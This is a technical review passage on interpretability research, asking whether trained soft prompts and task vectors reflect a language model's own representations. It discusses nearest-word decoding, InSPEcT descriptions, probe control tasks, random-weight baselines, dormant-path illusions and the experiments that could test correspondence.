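A trained vector might be readable if it uses the model's own representations. Soft prompts are the obvious place to start because they take the place of word embeddings. The simplest method replaces each trained vector with the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with it.

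Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. Their loss also pulled the prompt towards a text of their choice:

loss(P) = −log p(correct answer) + γ·‖P − E‖² / L

Here E holds the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The experiments used 62 texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. For example, a prompt that classifies the sentiment of film reviews could read as an instruction to reverse a review's sentiment.

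Pulling the vectors toward a chosen text lowered accuracy very little. On SST-2, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. The largest relative drop was on TREC, from 88.0% to 86.0%, with an overlap of 86%. A task was harder to hide behind a very short text. With four tokens, the prompts that kept their accuracy overlapped with the text by less than 60%.

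The result is less surprising given how little information the nearest word gives about a vector. Choosing one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, while a vector of 1,280 numbers at 16 bits each holds 20,480 bits. Multiplying a vector by 10 doesn't change its nearest word, because all the dot products grow by the same factor. Many vectors therefore have the same nearest word, and the model can respond to them differently.

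Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled their prompts towards misleading texts, so their result doesn't show what the words nearest to a trained vector indicate after ordinary training. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, coding or computer tasks. The prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings.

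Each vector started as the embedding of a randomly sampled token. After training, that token was still the nearest one for 84% to 100% of the vectors across six models, so reading each vector's nearest token would mostly recover its random starting point. Yet in five of the models, the vectors had moved far from their starting tokens, which remained nearest only because every other token was even further away. The median cosine similarity to the starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34 in these models. At that similarity, the starting direction accounts for 6% to 12% of a vector's squared length.

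This fits an earlier finding by Bailey and colleagues (2023). *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites that finding as evidence that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. A soft prompt vector always has a nearest word, however far away, so naming that word can make the two seem closer than they are.

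The sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS 20B, is an exception. Its vectors ended with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, an angle of less than three degrees. But the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, measured by KL divergence, between the original model's predictions and the improved model's, while the untrained starting vectors closed only 2%. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors may have grown or shrunk. Even so, they pointed in almost the same direction as ordinary words without having the effect of those words, so resemblance to natural inputs, at least by this measure, doesn't guarantee natural behaviour.

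### Reading a soft prompt through the model's own descriptions

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) instead has the model describe the soft prompt, using a method called InSPEcT. The researchers run the model on the soft prompt, copy the activations of its vectors at one layer, and paste them over placeholder tokens in a second prompt, at the same layer or a different one. The second prompt lists descriptions of other classification tasks and their labels, which encourages the model to continue by describing what the placeholders now contain.

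Ramati and colleagues trained twelve soft prompts for each task, saved them at several stages of training, and had the language model describe them in words. For one SST-2 prompt, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The researchers scored each description by how many of the task's labels it contained and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. Both scores tended to rise with the soft prompt's accuracy, and longer prompts were easier to read than short ones.

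The labels could account for much of this result, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears that training moves the vectors towards something the model can interpret. Training rewards a soft prompt for making "positive" and "negative" likely, and a model given those two words after a list of task descriptions can easily infer that the task is about sentiment. Late-layer task vectors for SST-2 likewise decode to the label words, whether or not they contain anything else about the task.

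Another experiment is harder to explain by labels alone. SNLI contains accidental patterns that let models guess the answer from single words. For example, "outside" is more common in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and asked the model which features the prompts used. During training, the model's descriptions came to include words from these patterns more often, and common words and randomly chosen ones slightly less often. When a description included a word from these patterns, the model also tended to predict the associated label too often for sentence pairs containing that word.

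These words are not labels, so the descriptions seem to reveal something about how the prompt works. The difference was highly significant in a sign test, but the data came from repeated snapshots of only ten prompts, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The researchers also didn't change the supposed feature to see whether the predictions changed with it.

InSPEcT's results depend on which two layers are used. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible combinations, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most of them produce nonsense. They searched for the combination whose descriptions best matched the correct ones, which is possible only for tasks whose descriptions are already known.

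They instead trained a translator, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA to turn soft prompts of 20 vectors into written instructions. They trained one version on 539 varied tasks. For tasks the translator had not seen, they gave its translations to the original model as ordinary prompts and measured how well the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts. They kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, while InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%.

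The 32% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers sampled ten translations per task and kept the one that worked best on training examples. But it probably understates how much of the task the translator recognised, since even the human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Much of what the soft prompts add may be details that instructions normally leave out, such as the exact form of the answers.

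A translation can be partly or completely wrong even when it reads fluently. In one task, the model had to decide whether one event could plausibly result from another and answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translation got both labels right but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. For SST-5, where the task is to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, the translator produced a fluent instruction about recognising invitations and calls for retweets.

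Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that they trained their translator on descriptions of what each task is, not how to solve it. So even a perfect translation would leave out the procedure the model follows, which is what researchers who study task vectors want to know.

Zhang and colleagues learned more about the procedure from the prompt's effects. With the GPT-OSS prompt for mathematics, the model became more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". The prompt seems to make the model question intermediate results before moving on. But an instruction to do that closed only 2.1% of the gap in predictions, and a longer version closed 1.6%. The researchers conclude that the soft prompt doesn't contain a message that anyone can put into words.

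That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. They tried only two such instructions, and the measure gives higher scores for matching the improved model's next-token predictions throughout its answers, including its habits of phrasing, which a short instruction can hardly convey. A fairer comparison with text would put the improved model's worked solutions in the prompt as examples.

### Whether a readable vector is the model's own

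A trained translator can name a vector's task even if the model doesn't represent the task in the same way. For example, someone could train a network to look at the frames that Elsayed and colleagues put around images and name the task each frame was for, but the frames would still be products of optimisation. A translator's success shows that a vector contains information about its task, which we should expect because the vector was produced from that task's data.

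It is better evidence if the unmodified model can read the vector, but even that isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B reads Kuratov's vector of random words almost perfectly, yet nobody would say that the model already had a representation of that list. InSPEcT's descriptions are stronger evidence because training didn't reward them. When the model names a feature such as the word "outside", the soft prompt must have affected something that the model also uses when it writes about texts. The verbal descriptions of functions in the work by Wang, Engels and colleagues are the same kind of evidence.

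The evidence would be more convincing for tasks with uninformative labels. If a soft prompt for sentiment used "A" and "B" as its answers and the model still wrote that the task was about sentiment, it couldn't have learned that from the labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues used a task close to this, in which the model had to fill a blank with one of two options and answer "A" or "B". Their translator described the task fairly well. InSPEcT, which is better evidence of the model's own understanding when it works, failed on this task and produced instructions about using the same words to create a new answer.

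An unreadable vector may still resemble the model's natural activations. Early-layer task vectors for SST-2 decode to unrelated fragments, but at that depth the model's own activations on prompts with examples don't clearly favour the label words either. Even a vector that matched those activations perfectly would probably decode to nonsense.

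## Controls that could tell representation from optimisation

Researchers have had much the same dispute about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations may encode the distinction, or the probe may just have learned which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the same probe on meaningless labels and counting only the difference in accuracy.

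They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and a set of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This second probe's accuracy on the real task shows little about ELMo, because it did almost as well on meaningless labels. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score only to 97.2%. Using less training data also raised selectivity on this task, probably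 because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels.

### Training vectors for arbitrary tasks

The same control for an antonym vector would keep the 240 training words but shuffle their answers, so that "hot" might go with "empty", and train a second vector in exactly the same way. Accuracy on new words would be useless for the comparison. The shuffled pairs follow no rule, so the second vector would score about zero on new words however flexible it was. Hewitt and Liang's probes could score well on the control because most of the test words also occurred in training. For task vectors, the comparison has to use the training words:

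selectivity = training accuracy on real antonyms − training accuracy on shuffled antonyms

If the two accuracies are close, fitting the antonyms is no evidence that the model had anything to contribute.

One could also shrink both vectors until they stop working, to see which one needs to be longer to work. Another test would be to train on 10, 20 or 40 word pairs and test on new words. Ten pairs of one-token words contain about 340 bits, at 17 bits per token, so if ten pairs were enough, nearly everything else needed for the task would have to come from the model. A fair control for this test would need a rule that the model is unlikely to have encountered in training, such as giving the antonym of words with an even number of letters and repeating all other words.

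The control should keep any pattern that could let a vector score well without doing the task. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation into another run will make the model answer correctly. Copying works more often for activations from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. For film reviews, the pattern to keep is the pair of permitted answers. If the control shuffles "positive" and "negative" among the reviews, the real vector and the control vector gain equally from making those two words more likely, and the gain cancels out when the two are compared.

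*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random-label controls because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation, which makes them a poor imitation of a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result more relevant to trained vectors, because it uses a prompt to extract information from the model. The prompt scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that all of the control score comes from the probe. The same doubt would apply to task vectors, since a high score on shuffled antonyms might partly reflect how good language models are at using arbitrary pairs in a prompt.

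Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, came closest to running this control on trained and extracted vectors. Their 29 tasks use pairs of sentence openings such as "The author near the senators", which continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which continues with "are". They look for a direction along which copying the activation from one sentence into the other changes the verb. One method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction by gradient descent. Another takes the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of sentence. In the control task, each method has to link the same inputs to arbitrary words.

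The table gives the effects, measured as changes in the log-odds of the two continuations:

| Pythia model | Trained: effect | Mean difference: effect | Trained: selectivity | Mean difference: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 10.24 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 8.88 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 3.31 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 2.85 |

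The trained direction had about three times the effect of the mean difference in every model tested, but after the correction it was only slightly ahead in the two smaller models and behind in the two larger ones. Most of its advantage came from being able to produce whatever mapping it was trained to produce, though this doesn't mean that the mean difference describes the model correctly. The result suggests that some of the 46-point gap between trained and extracted task vectors would disappear under a similar correction, although a task vector adds the same amount to every query and has less freedom than a swap between two sentences.

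The main experiments by Yang and colleagues include no control of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 random controls are enough for a significance test, because the chance that the real result beats all 20 by luck is 1 in 21. One of Yang and colleagues' vectors for SST-2 took 58 seconds to train, so training 20 controls would take about 20 minutes.

Trained vectors would probably show some selectivity. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) studied steering vectors that make a model reproduce a given text. It reports that ordinary sentences were much easier to store than random tokens, though a single vector could still hold up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. But selectivity measures only how much the model contributes, and a vector the model does not use could still score well.

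### Training vectors in a model with random weights

Another control is to train a vector for the same task in a copy of the model with random weights. Whatever the vector achieves there can't be due to the model's training. Researchers can't safely assume that a random network would score at chance level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a transformer with random weights.

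Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that random networks can do much more. They left the middle layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. With two layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, the networks reached 100% on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the text. Some had attention patterns like those of fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas explain that the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions in which the random layers already compute the right function. This requires a large network; with activations of 16 numbers, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of that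 size.

So a trained input can produce an algorithm that the layers were never trained to perform, but it doesn't follow that one injected vector could do the same. For modular addition, the token embeddings alone contain about 204,000 numbers, 50 times as many as a task vector for Llama 3.1 8B. More importantly, training adjusts a separate vector for every token, which controls how each input is represented, and the trained unembedding controls how the network's output is converted into an answer. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings, accuracy on new modular sums was 1.2%, although the other three tasks still worked. A task vector is the same for every query and changes neither the embeddings nor the unembedding.

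Random layers are also bad at using stored answers. Small networks with random middle layers learned 4.5% of a list of arbitrary associations, or 0.41 bits per trained number, while fully trained networks learned 80.5%. At 0.41 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers would hold about 1,700 bits, less than half of what 240 arbitrary one-token answers require. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* proves that prompts can control even a transformer whose embeddings and output layer are also random, but there the prompt supplies the answers, and the transformer averages them according to how similar their inputs are to the query.

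In a randomised Llama, a single vector would probably score close to zero on new antonyms and around 50% on SST-2, by raising the probability of the two labels. The control would then add little for antonyms, where accuracy on new words already shows that the vector relies on the model's knowledge. It would be more useful for classification, because it would show how much of the score requires no knowledge of reviews.

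Partly trained models might be more informative than random ones. The Pythia models are available as copies saved at many points during training, so one could train an antonym vector for each copy and also test that copy with examples in the prompt. If vectors started working at about the same point in training as examples, the two might well rely on the same mechanism. If vectors worked much earlier, they would be using the model's knowledge of antonyms in a way that examples don't yet.

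### A path that is normally dormant

Even in a fully trained model, an intervention can produce the right behaviour by an unusual route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that reads a number x, computes the three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x. The first activation copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input, so the path through it is dormant. The third passes the input to the output.

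Suppose a researcher wants to know where the network stores x. With x = 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). The researcher picks a direction and replaces the first run's component along it with the second run's. For the direction (0, 0, 1), the result is (1, 0, 5), and the output changes from 1 to 5. For the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5.

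Both directions seem to contain x, but in the second case the third activation is still 1. The output changed only because the swap moved the second activation away from zero, which no real input does. Nothing in gradient descent on the output favours the first direction.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction meant to carry the order of the two names. Swapping along this direction in the hidden units of one feedforward network removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping all the hidden units removed none of it. Keeping only the part of the direction that the network's output matrix can pass on reduced the effect to 13.5%. In the residual stream, by contrast, a trained direction reversed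 the answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% after the same correction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and treat such cases as facts about how networks represent things. They also note that the direction in the feedforward network changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, because several usually contribute.

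The reply's most interesting objection is that the correction also rejects the good direction in the toy network. Only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the direction (0, 0, 1) can affect the output, and a swap along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that stretching it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make matters worse, but in this example it returns the output to 5. The bad direction then also gives 5, because the parts that remain of the two directions differ only in length. Without the stretching, the bad direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the good direction's 1.8. Either way, the correction can't identify the dormant path in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the directions artificial here, since rotating the coordinates swaps them.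 The distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where earlier work had already established which components carry the order of the names.

For task vectors, the residual stream may be less safe than the GPT-2 result suggests. A swap can move an activation only as far as two real activations differ along the chosen direction, but a trained task vector can add any amount. In the toy network, a vector trained from zero to raise the output by 4 ends at (0, 1.6, 0.8). Of that 4, 3.2 comes from the second activation, which is zero on every real input. An extracted vector would be (4, 0, 4), which leaves that activation at zero.

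### Maps that can match anything

Researchers often compare a network with an explanation by fitting a function from one to the other. For example, to test whether a network follows some algorithm, they fit an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then swap one variable between two runs and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

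*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task if the map between them can be any invertible function. Such a match is therefore not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce every output.

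In practice, Sutter and colleagues found that the model didn't even need to be able to solve the task. Using the same kind of sentences about two people as Makelov and colleagues, they matched an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights and predicted the results of swaps with 100% accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight nonlinear layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that such analyses should treat generalisation as important.

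Tests that compare task vectors may have this flexibility, though a single task vector has nothing like it. For example, a linear map from trained vectors to extracted ones is evidence that they correspond only if it also fits tasks that weren't used to fit it. With seven tasks and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect linear map exists for practically any two sets of vectors, including random ones. Even the 3,096 tasks that Tikhonov and colleagues collected would be too few to prevent this.

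Restricting maps to linear ones also needs a justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. This is some support for linear maps, though researchers have mostly looked with linear methods. It is safer to fit no map and use the model's own layers for the translation.

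### Direct tests of correspondence

The controls above concern how much a trained vector owes to the model. Five other tests ask whether the vector, here θ, corresponds to something the model does when it reads examples:

| Test | If training finds what the model uses | If it only finds an input that works |
|---|---|---|
| Look for θ in activations on new prompts | More of θ appears when the prompt demonstrates the task | No more than with control vectors |
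| Project θ onto the directions of natural task activations | Most of its effect remains | Most of its effect disappears |
| Use θ with new label words | The model chooses better between the new labels | No improvement |
| Compare the effects of θ and an extracted vector some layers later | The effects become similar well before the output | They become similar only near the output |
| Remove the heads θ relies on and give ordinary examples | In-context learning suffers | It suffers little more than with random heads removed |

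One control is to look for the trained vector θ in the model's own activations. One would run the model on antonym examples that weren't used in training, measure each activation's component along θ, and do the same for other tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that extracted vectors worked mainly when they came from the colon before each answer in its prompts, so those colons are a likely place to look. Colons in antonym prompts should be compared with colons in other prompts, since colons differ from ordinary words whatever the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran a similar search for parts of extracted vectors and found the antonym feature active in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues compared activations with and without examples on a few summary measures, but their main experiments don't search for the trained vector itself. Finding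 θ in the activations wouldn't show that the model uses it. To test that, one would subtract the component along θ while the model reads examples and see whether it stops giving antonyms.

One could **project the trained vector** θ onto the natural task directions and measure accuracy again. These are the directions in which the model's last-token activations after reading examples vary most across many tasks. In the toy network, the only natural direction is (1, 0, 1). Projecting the trained vector (0, 1.6, 0.8) onto it leaves (0.4, 0, 0.4), which raises the output by 0.4 instead of 4. Rescaled to the trained vector's length, the projection still raises the output by only about 1.3. The extracted vector is unchanged by the projection.

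The number of directions used in the projection matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a set of 64 directions contains on average 1.6% of a random vector's squared length, but a set of 2,048 contains half, so almost any vector would partly survive the projection. A vector for shuffled antonyms would be a good comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues confined a search to natural directions from the start, which shows that working solutions exist there but not that unrestricted training finds them. The main experiments on trained task vectors don't include the projection.

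**Changing the labels.** Yang and colleagues ran part of this test by applying their SNLI vector to six other tasks. It scored well above zero only on RTE, which shares two of SNLI's labels, but the other tasks differed from SNLI in more than their labels. A cleaner version would keep SST-2's film reviews and replace "positive" and "negative" with other words, such as "good" and "bad". The prompt would have to name the new labels, because the vector can't be expected to supply words it was never trained on, and the scoring should count only those two words. SST-2 may be too easy for this test, since the model mostly ranks the labels correctly without a vector.

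A trained vector's failure on this test would be hard to interpret unless extracted vectors passed it. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors encode the language and format of the prompts they were extracted from, so the model's own representation of a task may also include the task's labels.

**Comparing later effects.** For each vector, one would measure what the layers between the injection point and a later layer l add in response:

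response(θ) = h(l, with θ) − h(l, without θ) − θ

The last term matters because the residual stream carries θ itself to later layers. If two vectors are nearly perpendicular, leaving them in the measured responses could hide a similarity between those responses. The responses to the trained and extracted vectors could then be compared on the same queries, both with each other and with the change that examples in the prompt produce. Repeating the comparison with a vector for another task would show how much similarity to expect from any strong intervention.

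Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that trained and extracted refusal vectors work through largely the same connections, and Jacob G-W's code vectors converged at a layer where their training required them to. For task vectors, Yang and colleagues showed that the model begins to favour the label words at a similar depth whether it is given trained vectors or examples. None of these experiments compares the full responses to trained and extracted vectors for the same task.

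**Removing the heads.** Researchers have done the two halves of this test separately. Yang and colleagues removed the heads that mattered most when θ was in place, and accuracy with θ fell. Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads while models read ordinary examples, and in-context learning got worse. The missing experiment would select heads by their response to θ, then remove them when the model is given examples in the prompt without θ.

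The two sets of heads may differ even if θ is the model's own representation, because function-vector heads help write the task into the last token, while the heads that respond to θ read it from there. The heads that respond to θ should instead be compared with the heads above the injection point that matter most when the model has examples. Llama 3.1 8B has 512 heads above layer 16, so two unrelated selections of the top 10% would share about five heads.

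In-context learning could also survive the removal because other pathways in the network compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns of this possibility, stressing that networks often have several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Conversely, a drop in accuracy could just mean that the heads help the model read the query. If the heads carry the task, removing them should harm performance more on antonyms learned from examples than on unrelated tasks, or on antonyms in ordinary sentences where the model needs no examples.
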